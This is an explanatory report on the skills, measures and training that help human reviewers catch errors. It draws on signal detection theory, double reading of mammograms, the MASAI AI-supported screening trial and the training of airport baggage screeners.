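# What skills and training make human reviewers good at catching AI mistakes

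## What it means to catch an error, and how it is measured

A human reviewer of AI output checks what a system has written, decided or done, and can accept, correct or reject it before it reaches the people who rely on it. Radiologists do this with software that marks suspicious spots on scans, programmers with code that a model wrote, and annotators (people paid to label or rate data) with chatbot answers. The European Union's AI Act will require people to oversee high-risk systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call such oversight a critical and perhaps final safeguard, but they note that overseers can miss bad outputs, notice them and fail to step in, or add errors of their own.

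Psychologists and radiologists studied this kind of failure long before chatbots, in people who check X-rays, luggage and printed text. Much of what we can say about reviewing AI, including how to measure performance, comes from that work.

### Checking is a different job from producing

Suppose a reviewer has to check 1,000 answers from a language model, most of them right. All of them are fluent, so the wrong ones don't look any worse than the others. A person who had written the answers would remember which parts were shaky. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), an essay on office work after the keyboard, argues that quality control used to be part of composing, because the writer understood every choice, and that checking becomes separate work once a machine does the composing. Its example is a physician who audits AI-written clinical notes instead of writing them. *The Impact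 of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 office workers, who reported that their effort was shifting towards verifying information and fitting the AI's answers into their work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, though this is a correlation in self-reports.

*Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* recounts contradictory evidence on whether knowing a text helps people proofread it. In some experiments, reading a passage beforehand made proofreading faster and more accurate, but in another, people detected fewer errors the better they knew the text. These results don't establish that authors are good at checking their own work. A reviewer probably lacks knowledge of the reasons behind the words more than familiarity with the wording.

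Fluency matters because it removes the errors that people find most easily. Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, gave 48 adults passages with 24 errors in each. They found and corrected 76% of the spelling errors, 63% of the grammar errors and 39% of the errors of meaning, such as a "never" that reversed the sense of a sentence. A spelling error is visible in a single word, but a reader has to compare several words or sentences to notice an error of meaning. Language models seldom misspell, so their reviewers mostly face errors of meaning.

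Omissions may be even harder to catch. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI reviewing tools on them. Seven errors got past every tool, and all seven were deletions. *For the record*, a review of voice software in healthcare, reports that clinicians checking machine-drafted notes also struggle with omissions, because they have to notice something that isn't there. But the same review reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

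### Four steps that can fail separately

To catch an error, a reviewer has to look in the right place, recognise the error, decide to flag it, and act on that decision. A failure at any step lets the error through, and the remedy depends on which step failed. For example, teaching reviewers more about the subject won't help if they never open the relevant file.

Radiology has the best evidence on the first three steps, because eye trackers can partly tell them apart. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes the standard scheme. In a search error, the radiologist's eyes never land on the abnormality. In a recognition error, they land on it only briefly. In a decision error, the radiologist looks at it for some time but doesn't report it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports figures from early work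 by Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine, in which radiologists searched chest X-rays for nodules. About 30% of the errors were search errors, 25% were recognition errors, with a gaze of under 600 milliseconds, and 45% were decision errors, with a longer gaze.

Those shares don't carry over to other tasks. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports different shares for several tasks, including a simulated flight through the colon in which there were almost no search errors and most errors were recognition errors. The line between recognition and decision errors is also imprecise. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* notes that it depends on a single cut-off in gaze time, although different abnormalities take different times to recognise.

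Text has no such precise instrument, but Shafto's experiment contains a rough equivalent. In half the passages she set the errors in bold italics, so readers only had to correct them. Their success rate rose from 59% to 83%, so more than half of the failures came from not finding the error. Readers failed to correct the rest even when the errors were marked. To find an error in AI output, a reviewer may also need to open the cited source or run the code, rather than just reread the answer.

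The last step gets less attention. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes a 1992 classification of 182 problem cases. In a few of them, the radiologist had seen the abnormality but the report did not convey the point to the treating doctor. Gaube and colleagues treat acting as a separate condition of oversight. They say the overseer needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and an intervention must be feasible at that moment. They also note that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance, and that people are poor at long passive monitoring, where detection tends to fall over time (the vigilance decrement).

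### Catch rate, false alarm rate and prevalence

The catch rate is the share of errors that a reviewer flags. Medical researchers call it sensitivity, and psychologists call it the hit rate. The false alarm rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer flags. Prevalence is the share of all items that contain an error. Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors become rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect.

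A catch rate means little without a false alarm rate. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of a memory test in which a person sees 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and answers "yes" every time. That person would get a perfect score even with no memory of the faces. In Litvak's benchmark, the best AI tool caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, but Litvak did not measure false alarms, so we can't tell how much of that score reflects an ability to distinguish errors from correct work and how much reflects a tendency to flag things.

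Measuring the catch rate also requires knowing where the errors are, and in ordinary work nobody does. Wolfe notes that a patient with a missed cancer can leave the clinic without the researcher ever learning of the miss. This is why reviewers are tested with planted errors, which are known errors that someone puts into the work stream, and gold items, which have an established correct answer.

### Discrimination and criterion

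Signal detection theory is the standard way to combine the two rates, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed it for people who oversee AI. The theory assumes that each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. This evidence forms two bell curves, one for wrong items and one for right items, which overlap because some right items look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer sets a threshold and flags any item whose evidence exceeds it.

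That picture has two quantities in it. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations: how well the reviewer tells wrong items from right ones, whatever their readiness to flag. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the reviewer needs before flagging, measured from the midpoint between the curves. The formulas are

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

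c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 flags right and wrong items equally often. A positive c means reluctance to flag, a negative c readiness.

Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 answers in the queue are wrong, a prevalence of 5%. Reviewer A catches 80% of the errors with a false alarm rate of 10%. Reviewer B catches 60% with a false alarm rate of 2%.

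| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught (of 50) | 40 | 30 |
| Errors missed | 10 | 20 |
| Correct answers wrongly flagged (of 950) | 95 | 19 |
| Verdicts that are right | 89.5% | 96.1% |
| d′ | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.9 |

B discriminates slightly better than A but misses twice as many errors, because B's criterion requires a lot of evidence before flagging anything. If B relaxed that criterion until the false alarm rate reached A's 10%, the model predicts that B would catch about 85% of the errors, or 42, with no gain in skill. Whether B should do so depends on how the harm from missed errors compares with the work of handling false flags. A's ten extra catches come with 76 extra false flags, each of which someone has to deal with.

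A higher catch rate alone does not show that training has made reviewers better at detecting errors. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) told 31 professional airport screeners, in some blocks of the test, to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Ten of them barely changed their behaviour. Among the other 21, the catch rate for familiar items rose from 79% to 90%, but the false alarm rate also rose, from 9% to 25%. They took longer over each bag, but eye tracking showed no reliable change in how often they looked at the prohibited item. The instruction had changed how they decided whether to pass a bag. A trainer who reported only the catch rate could have presented the effect of this one instruction as an improvement of 11 percentage points.

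Unfortunately d′ is not a perfect referee either. In that experiment it fell from 2.25 to 2.01 as the screeners relaxed, although nothing suggests that they had become worse at telling bags apart. The formula assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. For bags they aren't, possibly because some prohibited items are obvious and others very hard to see, which spreads out the evidence from dangerous bags. Sterchi and colleagues recommend adding a measure that gives the false alarm rate less weight:

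d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(catch rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

with s at about 0.5 to 0.6 for X-ray images of baggage. At 0.6 the screeners' scores were 2.03 and 2.08, practically unchanged. Applied to the two reviewers above, the same formula gives A 1.95 and B 1.80, which reverses their order. The right value of s for AI-written text could well be different. And with only 50 errors to go on, B's lead of 0.2 in d′ is smaller than its own standard error of roughly 0.3, so the sensible reading is that A and B discriminate about equally well and differ in criterion.

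A better test measures each reviewer at several thresholds, which is easy to do with confidence ratings. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), a study of people who check face-recognition matches, 814 volunteers signed up to rate pairs of faces on a scale from −3 (certainly different people) to 3 (certainly the same person). The researchers computed d′ and c at each of six cut-offs. Plotting the catch rate against the false alarm rate at every cut-off gives a curve, and the area under it measures discrimination without relying on one threshold. If a reviewer catches all 25 of 25 planted errors, the z-score of the catch rate has no finite value. Wixted gives the usual correction, which is to count 24.5 out of 25, but using more test items would be better.

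### What accuracy and agreement leave out

A reviewer who approved all 1,000 answers unread would score 95% in the table's row of right verdicts, well above A's score, but would catch no errors. When most items are correct, accuracy mainly measures how a reviewer treats correct items.

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same split in real people. The study asked 24 professionals to judge 15 GPT-5 answers to critical-thinking questions, seven of which contained a planted error. Depending on the length of the answers, participants correctly judged an estimated 71% to 81% of the right ones but only 25% to 54% of the wrong ones. They did worst on short answers, flagging about 25% of the wrong ones and 29% of the right ones, a d′ of roughly zero. If only 5% of answers were wrong, those rates would still give an accuracy of 69%, so an overall score would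 hide the problem. The sample is small, and the margins of error are wide.

People often attribute such results to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. The participants had such evidence, since the researchers had altered only the final conclusion and left the reasoning above it intact. But they may just have failed to follow the logic. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires experiments that compare people with and without the machine's answer.

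A reviewer's criterion can also shift without a change in accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some of them saw recommendations from GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed reliably between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present. Participants who knew more about the material discriminated better, but their criterion was no different. A "hit" in this experiment meant finding a theme rather than catching an AI mistake, so the results don't show how such a shift affects the catch rate. A rise in accuracy is also ambiguous. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models that check other models' recommendations, notes that the checker may have become better at telling good recommendations from bad ones or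 may simply have become more suspicious, and the two call for opposite changes in design.

Calibration is another property, defined as how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. A reviewer who is right on 90% of the verdicts they hold with 90% confidence is well calibrated at that level, even if they catch few errors. Signal detection theory predicts that more confident verdicts will usually be more accurate, but their accuracy can still be well below the reviewer's confidence.

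Agreement between reviewers is easy to measure without knowing the right answers, but it doesn't establish accuracy, since two people who approve everything agree perfectly. Even when reviewers are conscientious, the number of errors that get past both depends on whether they miss the same ones. If A's and B's misses were independent, about 4 of the 50 errors would get past both. If B missed all 10 errors that A missed, all 10 would. *Errors in visual search* (Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, 2024) distinguishes random misses from misses that recur whenever a target is in a particular place in a particular scene. Adding a second reviewer works well against random misses but may not help much with misses caused by the item itself. The answer key can contain shared misses too. Wolfe explains that in radiology the "truth" about an image may be the consensus of a panel of radiologists. If the whole panel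 overlooks an error, the key lists it as a correct answer, and a reviewer who catches it is marked as raising a false alarm.

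## Mammogram readers: second readings, test sets and feedback

Breast screening offers some of the best evidence on how much a second reviewer adds, because many missed cancers are later discovered. A radiologist checks X-ray images of a woman who usually has no symptoms, and either passes them or recalls her for further tests. If she has a tumour that the radiologist missed, she may well notice it before her next screening appointment, and researchers can then find the diagnosis in her hospital records. Doctors call this an interval cancer. Researchers add the interval cancers to the cancers that readers found, and can then calculate the share that readers catch in ordinary work without planting any errors.

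### Two readers and a rule for disagreements

European programmes normally have two people read every mammogram, and Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009) describe the ways of doing this in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*. The second reader may or may not be able to see the first reader's verdict. When the two disagree about whether to recall a woman, some programmes recall her. Others have the readers discuss the case until they reach a consensus, or have someone else arbitrate.

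Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 screens in a Dutch region where the second radiologist did not see the first's verdict and a flag from either led to a recall. The first readers alone would have recalled 3.0% of the women and found 6.2 cancers per 1,000 screens. Adding the second readers raised those figures to 3.6% and 7.0, but false positives (recalled women who did not have cancer) also rose, from 23.4 to 28.7 per 1,000. The second readers added 612 recalls, and 82 of those women had cancer. That is 13%, compared with 21% of the women the first readers recalled, so the extra recalls were less reliable but still useful.

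Recalling patients whenever either reader flags a mammogram raises both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. The pair had a looser criterion than one reader (c fell from about 0.7 to 0.5), but it also told cancers from healthy tissue somewhat better (d′ rose from about 2.5 to 2.8).

How large should the gain have been? If each of two readers catches 70% of the cancers and their misses are independent, only 9% get past both:

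1 − (1 − 0.7)² = 0.91

Real pairs of readers do much worse than this. The table adds the earlier programme that Duijm and colleagues studied, and one from *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study that used human readers as its benchmark. The last column assumes the second reader is as good as the first.

| Programme | Rule for disagreements | False recalls per 1,000, one reader → two | Caught by one reader | Caught by two | Expected if independent |
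|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2013–15 | Recall on either flag | 23 → 29 | 71% | 81% | 92% |
| Netherlands, 2003–06 | Consensus | 8 → 9 | 64% | 69% | 87% |
| Denmark, 2014–18 | Arbitration | 22 → 21 | 64% | 74% | 87% |

In the study by Coolen and colleagues, the first readers missed 250 of the 866 cancers that were eventually found. The second readers caught 82 of those 250, whereas independent second readers would have caught about 178.

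Much of this shortfall isn't the second reader's fault. Some interval cancers grow after the screening appointment, and others leave no visible mark on the image. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, cite reviews in which experts who knew about the cancer re-examined the old images and could see it in only 20–25% of cases. If we apply the upper figure to the 162 Dutch interval cancers and exclude the invisible ones, the first readers missed about 128 visible cancers, and the second readers caught 64% of them. This rough estimate is much closer to the 83% of visible cancers that the first readers caught. The remaining gap probably comes from tumours so faint that most people would miss them.

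### Does it matter who the second reader is, and what they know?

Second readings helped far less in the older Dutch programme. They found 37 of the roughly 278 cancers that the first readers had missed, or 13%, against 33% in the later study. In the older programme, the second reader could see the first reader's verdict but aimed not to look. This may have influenced the second opinion, but the two programmes also differed in other ways. The older one used film, and its radiologists recalled very few women (1.24% on a single reading). Coolen and colleagues cite a more direct comparison, by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, in which blinded reading found more cancers than non-blinded reading but also produced more false recalls.

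A second reader with different training may help too. Duijm and colleagues also had pairs of radiographers, the staff who take the images, read every mammogram. One radiologist and two radiographers, recalling a woman if any of them flagged her mammogram, would have caught 75.2% of the cancers, compared with 68.6% for two radiologists. They would also have recalled more women (1.96% compared with 1.36%), so a looser criterion for recall explains part of the difference.

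At monthly meetings, radiologists took a second look at 713 mammograms that only radiographers had flagged, this time knowing what the radiographers had seen. They recalled 122 of the women and found 36 cancers. Among the women they did not recall, 28 turned out to have a cancer that matched the radiographers' finding. These were decision errors, because the radiologists saw the suspicious spot and judged it harmless.

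The rule for settling disagreements involves a similar risk. Martiniussen and colleagues studied 487,118 women in Norway, where two radiologists read each mammogram independently and then discuss any case that either scored above "normal". For 23% of the cancers that the programme found, only one of the two readers had flagged the case, so a single reading might have missed many of them. But the radiologists also dismissed 30,242 women after discussion. Of these, 117 developed an interval cancer and 277 more had a cancer found at the next screening round.

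Even so, the Norwegian rule looks sensible. Recalling all the dismissed women would have meant about 77 recalls for each of those cancers, some of which would not yet have been visible. In the later Dutch study, there were between seven and eight extra recalls by second readers per cancer. The discussion lets Norwegian readers flag anything slightly odd without sending every such woman for tests. Arbitration had a similar benefit in Denmark, where the catch rate rose by ten percentage points with no increase in false recalls.

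All of these studies compare one verdict with two on the same images, so they can show what the second verdict added without a separate control group. They can't show how a radiologist would read with no second reader. Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that their first readers knew someone else would look at the images, and might have behaved differently otherwise.

### How readers learn

BreastScreen Australia, the national screening programme, requires new radiologists to complete 2,000 shadow reads before they report on their own. Tavakoli Taba, Hossain and colleagues (2017) describe the process in *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists*. The newcomer reads the same women's mammograms as a working radiologist, under the same conditions. A senior radiologist then goes through the cases with the newcomer, including those on which the two readings agreed,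 and points out missed cancers and needless recalls.

Readers continue to get feedback after that, with biopsy results every month and a personal report every three months. The report lists how many mammograms they read, their recall rate, and the cancers they found and missed. Many also work in the clinics that examine recalled women, where they learn what a suspicious shadow turned out to be. One radiologist told the researchers that this work had taught readers to recognise cancers that look like normal tissue.

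Because cancers are rare, a reader's catch rate is hard to measure. *Look how far we have come*, an account of Australian training for readers, gives a rate of 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women screened in rich countries. At that rate, 2,000 shadow reads contain 16 to 30 cancers, as does a year's work for someone who reads the Australian minimum of 2,000 mammograms. With 20 cancers, a reader whose true catch rate is 75% could easily score 65% or 85% by luck. It can therefore take several years of records to tell whether someone reads badly, and several more to tell whether retraining helped.

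Test sets are one way to avoid this problem. PERFORMS, which began in Britain in 1991, and BREAST, which Australian researchers developed in 2011, both give readers sets of 60 real mammograms with far more cancers than a normal list. British readers have to take part in PERFORMS as routine quality assurance. *Radiologist Self-training* (Lewis, Borecky and colleagues, 2022) describes the BREAST procedure. Twenty of the 60 women have biopsy-confirmed cancer, and the other 40 were still clear two years later. The reader marks the centre of anything suspicious and rates it on a confidence scale. Afterwards, the reader reviews the cases, sees where each cancer was, and gets an overall score that can be compared with other people's.

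A test set takes about an hour and a half, and in that time a reader sees roughly as many cancers as in a year of screening at the minimum volume. Test sets are less realistic than screening because one case in three is a cancer instead of one in a hundred, and readers know this.

### Do the test scores mean anything?

Test-set scores do predict real screening performance, but only weakly for an individual reader. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*, matched the test scores of 447 British readers with three years of their real screening records. Readers with better scores found more cancers, but the correlation was only 0.19, so the scores explained under 4% of the variation between readers in cancers found. The scores had no reliable link with how many women a reader recalled for further tests.

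An earlier analysis, *The relationship between breast screening readers' real-life performance* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2018), covered 533 readers and compared the share of each reader's recalls that were cancers in the test with the same share in practice. The abstract reports a "strong, positive correlation", but the coefficient was 0.141. With two readers picked at random, the one who did better on the test would also do better in practice roughly 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

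Test scores are probably more closely related to real detection rates than these results show. A test with twenty or so cancers gives noisy scores, real detection rates are noisy too, and everyone in the sample had already qualified as a reader, which leaves less variation to explain. Test sets seem good enough to identify a group of readers who might need help, but it would be hard to defend ranking individual readers, or dismissing one, based on a single set.

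It is less certain whether the practice itself makes people better. Lewis and colleagues cite research in which yearly practice with BREAST raised diagnostic performance by up to 30%. Early studies of this kind compared people who chose to come back with their own earlier scores on the same platform, and these people may have improved anyway or just got used to the test. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* describes a more targeted exercise in Vietnam, where radiologists got immediate feedback on each case. Afterwards they were better at spotting masses with spiky outlines, one of the ways cancer can appear, but this too was a before-and-after comparison on test images.

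Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, compared 41 Australian readers' results in real screening during the two years before and the two years after each reader's first BREAST test. The median detection rate rose from 55.2 to 61.6 cancers per 10,000 women, but the change narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The study had no comparison group, so the rise could reflect better equipment, an older population or further years of practice.

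The details are not very convincing either. Detection rose in 28 readers, who had started low, and fell in 13, who had started high, so that each group ended roughly where the other had begun. Chance alone tends to produce this pattern when detection rates are noisy, because an unusually bad spell is usually followed by a better one. The readers whose detection rose also caught more cancers on the test, but they wrongly flagged more healthy women and were no better overall at telling women with cancer from healthy women. Qenam and colleagues see real improvement in the fact that these readers also located tumours more accurately. But a reader who marks more spots will also hit more tumours, so greater readiness to flag could explain most of that result.

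Qenam and colleagues also cite an earlier study from their group. Among people who read about 2,000 cases a year, those who had used test sets improved relative to those who hadn't. The comparison makes this better evidence, though the readers weren't assigned at random and keener ones may have signed up.

False recalls had been growing in British breast screening, so in October 2021 PERFORMS offered an optional "specificity set" to help readers recognise features that look odd but don't need a recall. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening readers?*, report on 317 readers who did this set and the ordinary sets before and after it. These readers recalled 37.1% of the cases in the set before and 34.5% in the set after. The share of healthy women they correctly passed rose from 83.3% to 88.0%, so false recalls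 fell by more than a quarter.

It would be impressive if 60 cases caused this change, but the abstract reports no control group. The "before" and "after" sets also contained different women, so the later one may just have been easier. Readers who skipped the optional 60-case set could have served as a comparison. The abstract also gives no catch rate for cancers, so we can't tell whether readers learned to recognise harmless features or just became more reluctant to flag.

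### What experience consists of

Everybody agrees that experienced readers are better, and the gap is large at the start of a career. In Chen's *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers on the PERFORMS scheme* (2016), 59 newcomers found 72% of the cancers in a difficult set and 726 more experienced readers found 86%. (The abstract's text and figures disagree about which group did better on healthy women, but the experienced readers come out ahead in d′ either way, by about 0.4 to 0.6.)

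Further years of experience seem to add little. Duijm and colleagues followed eight radiologists with three to eight years of screening experience, and their months of experience had almost no correlation with how many cancers they found (r = 0.06). Their individual catch rates nevertheless ranged from 51.5% to 75.0%. Eight people are too few to rule out a modest effect of experience, but something else must account for much of that spread. Part of it was readiness to flag, since the radiologists who recalled more women also caught more cancers.

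Yearly volume has more support, and Australian accreditation is based on it. But Lewis and colleagues found that the advantage of high-volume readers varied with where they took the test. At conference workshops, radiologists who read over 100 mammograms a week caught 85% of the cancers, and those who read fewer caught 75%. Among radiologists who took the test at work, the figures were 79% and 75%. The venue itself probably wasn't responsible, because 13 screening radiologists who did tests in both places scored about the same in each. More likely, the busy readers who go to workshops are particularly keen or expert, so high volume may partly be a marker of keenness or expertise.

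Two of the eight Dutch radiologists were dedicated breast specialists, and they found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader caught. These two also analysed the programme's results and ran the quality sessions for their colleagues, so they saw more outcomes than anyone else. We therefore can't tell from this study whether specialisation or feedback explains their result.

The Australian radiologists whom Tavakoli Taba and colleagues interviewed disagreed about the importance of volume and feedback. One called the number of images "the bottom line", while another said that feedback had mattered more. Most thought that a person could read a great many mammograms without improving if they never learned the outcomes. This is the opinion of 17 people, but it is plausible, because a radiologist who misses a cancer will go on believing that the image was normal unless a report arrives months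 or years later. None of these studies varied volume and feedback separately, so they can't separate their effects.

### MASAI: software takes over part of the second reading

The Swedish MASAI trial has since tested how far a screening programme can reduce its use of second readers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The software also marked suspicious spots, but the marks were hidden at first, and radiologists were told to turn them on only after reading the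 images themselves.

Radiologists in the AI group made 44% fewer readings and found 338 cancers, against 262 in the other group. False positives were almost the same, at 772 and 765. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results after two years of follow-up. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that the AI method was not appreciably worse, and it did.

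This is much stronger evidence than any test-set result, because the trial assigned women to a method at random. But it doesn't show which part of the method produced the gain. The radiologists could see the risk score from the beginning, and the researchers intended a high score to make them readier to recall a woman and a low score to make them more reluctant. So the gain may come from the marks, from a recall threshold that shifted with the risk score, or from sending the second reader to the cases that most needed one. Hernström and colleagues also suggest that the radiologists got better at working with the AI as the trial went on.

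Other designs reduce the second reader's role even further. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which one radiologist plus AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone did about as well.

In MASAI, radiologists made the final decision. The AI labelled 1.2% of the examinations as extra-high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them. They therefore overruled the AI in most of these cases, and there would have been many more false positives if they hadn't. About 92% of the examinations, which the AI had rated fairly low risk, were read by a single radiologist, with no colleague to catch a miss.

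Of the 16 radiologists who did this, 14 had more than five years of experience in screening, and 11 read over 5,000 examinations a year. The trial doesn't show how newcomers would perform, or how they would gain experience in a programme with 44% fewer readings. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt the method. Unless those regions set cases aside for training, their new readers will have fewer chances to practise the judgement that the method depends on.

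## Airport baggage screeners: aptitude tests, image training and planted threats

Many airports choose baggage screeners with an aptitude test, keep training them on pictures of threats, and plant fake threats in their daily work to see whether they notice. They do this because they can't count misses the way breast-screening programmes do, since a knife that gets past a screener may never be found, while a missed cancer usually comes to light within a few years.

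A screener looks at an X-ray image of a tray or bag and either clears it or sends it for a hand search. Screeners usually spend around six seconds on each image, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019). X-rays pass through most objects, so the outlines of a knife, a laptop and a shoe may overlap. The colours indicate material, with metal in blue and most explosives in orange, but a lot of food and fabric is orange too. Screeners can also reject a bag because it is too cluttered to judge.

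### Choosing screeners

Schwaninger, Hardmeier and Hofer (2005), in *Aviation Security Screeners Visual Abilities & Visual Knowledge Measurement*, distinguish visual knowledge (what prohibited items look like on an X-ray) from visual ability (picking them out when the bag is full or they lie at an odd angle). The X-Ray Object Recognition Test (ORT) measures visual ability. Applicants see 256 black-and-white images for four seconds each, and half of the images contain a gun or a knife. Most people know the shapes of guns and knives, so beginners can take the test without training. The images vary in how full the bag is, how much other objects overlap the weapon, and whether the weapon appears from the front or rotated.

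Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger (2006) report a correlation of 0.41 between 86 working screeners' ORT scores and their detection of planted threats over 17 months. If two screeners were picked at random, the one with the better test score would also do better at work about 63% of the time. For British mammogram readers, the correlation between test scores and cancers found was only 0.19. Planted threats may give a steadier measure of performance because there are more of them to score than cancers. A separate test of visual knowledge predicted screeners' work even better (0.54), but it is less useful for hiring because beginners haven't yet learned what most threats look like.

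Hardmeier and colleagues also compared 101 screeners who were hired using the ORT with 453 who were hired without it. After about a year in the job, the ORT group was better at detecting prohibited items than the others, who had almost ten years' experience on average. But this wasn't a randomised comparison. The ORT group was 14 years younger on average, and 70% of them were men, compared with 31% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for age and experience (but not sex), the selection method explained about 7% of the variation in scores.

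Screeners' skill doesn't seem to come from a general talent for searching. In *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*, Hättenschwiler, Merks and colleagues (2019) tested 128 students and 112 professional screeners on a simulated baggage task modelled on the ORT and on finding a letter T among very similar Ls. The professionals were far better with baggage (d_a 2.6 vs. 1.6) but no better with letters (d′ 1.0 in both groups). Everyone also took ten tests of visual and mental abilities. Visual processing and short-term memory predicted success with baggage, but processing speed didn't. Leaving aside the gap between students and professionals, these abilities explained about 23% of the variation in baggage performance. Some of the professionals' advantage may come from selection, because many European airports hire with tests like the ORT, and much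 of the rest probably comes from training.

To identify people who can find rare targets, Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, had 141 students search for a T among Ls. The students found 58% of the Ts when half of the displays contained one, but 40% when a tenth did. Five measures together explained 52% of the variation in how well students did with rare targets: their performance with common targets, visual working memory, sustained attention, control of attention, and introversion. Performance with common targets explained about 45% by itself. The students who scored well on these measures didn't raise more false alarms. Students who found more of the rare targets also tended to search longer before deciding that a display contained no T (a correlation of 0.79).

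This could make hiring much easier, because an employer could test applicants with common targets. If threats appeared in 0.3% of the test images, as cancers do in some screening programmes, an applicant would have to look at thousands of images to get a reliable score. But the students were looking for a single letter, and it is uncertain how well their results apply to trained staff who look for many kinds of threat.

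### Training on images

Few people have seen a homemade bomb on an X-ray. Computer-based training shows screeners many bags, has them judge each one, and then shows the answer. One such program, X-Ray Tutor, begins with threats in easy views and uncluttered bags. As a trainee improves, it rotates the threats, covers more of them with other objects, and uses fuller bags. Trainees have to click on the threat, and the program then highlights it and offers information about it. They see 150 to 300 images in a 20-minute session, to build up a memory of each object from many angles.

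At two European airports, 181 screeners used X-Ray Tutor for about 20 minutes a week, while 191 used conventional programs that had fewer threats and didn't adapt to the individual. After three months, the X-Ray Tutor users scored about one standard deviation higher in detection sensitivity (d′) at both airports. One of the conventional programs produced no measurable improvement even after six months, so practice alone isn't enough. However, the researchers had to rely on the security companies' word that the comparison groups had trained for as long. Screeners were initially much worse at detecting bombs than guns, but after six months with X-Ray Tutor they were slightly better at detecting bombs. They improved least with knives, which are small and have few distinctive features.

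The skill carried over to some new threats. On test items that resembled the trained ones but were not in the training program, screeners improved by roughly three quarters as much as on the trained items. This doesn't show that they would recognise a threat of an unfamiliar shape. In other experiments, detection fell sharply when researchers replaced the practised items with new ones of the same category. Donnelly and colleagues describe a further experiment in which practice made people better at identifying a target once they had looked at it, but no more likely to look at it. Part of that improvement applied only to the images they had practised with.

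Practice may reduce false alarms more than misses. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013), ten novices searched 2,000 lung scans for three kinds of lesion. Between the first session and the last, their miss rate stayed at around 5–7%, but their false alarm rate fell from 9.0% to 2.0%, apparently because they had learned what normal lungs look like.

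A four-year study of 5,717 screeners, cited in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019), found that the gains from training were large up to around 50 hours and then levelled off. European rules require at least six hours of image training and testing every six months, so a screener who did only the minimum would take about four years to reach 50 hours. Even experienced screeners need to learn about new threats, however. GAO, the US government's audit office, reports in *Aviation Security* (2020) that the Transportation Security Administration has revised its training since 2015 in response to undercover tests and reports of emerging threats.

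### Why people miss rare targets

The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, can be large. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an artificial baggage task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when researchers reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%. In older experiments on rare signals, as Wolfe notes, the signals quickly disappeared. A screening image stays on display until the person moves on, so people miss targets even when they have time to find them.

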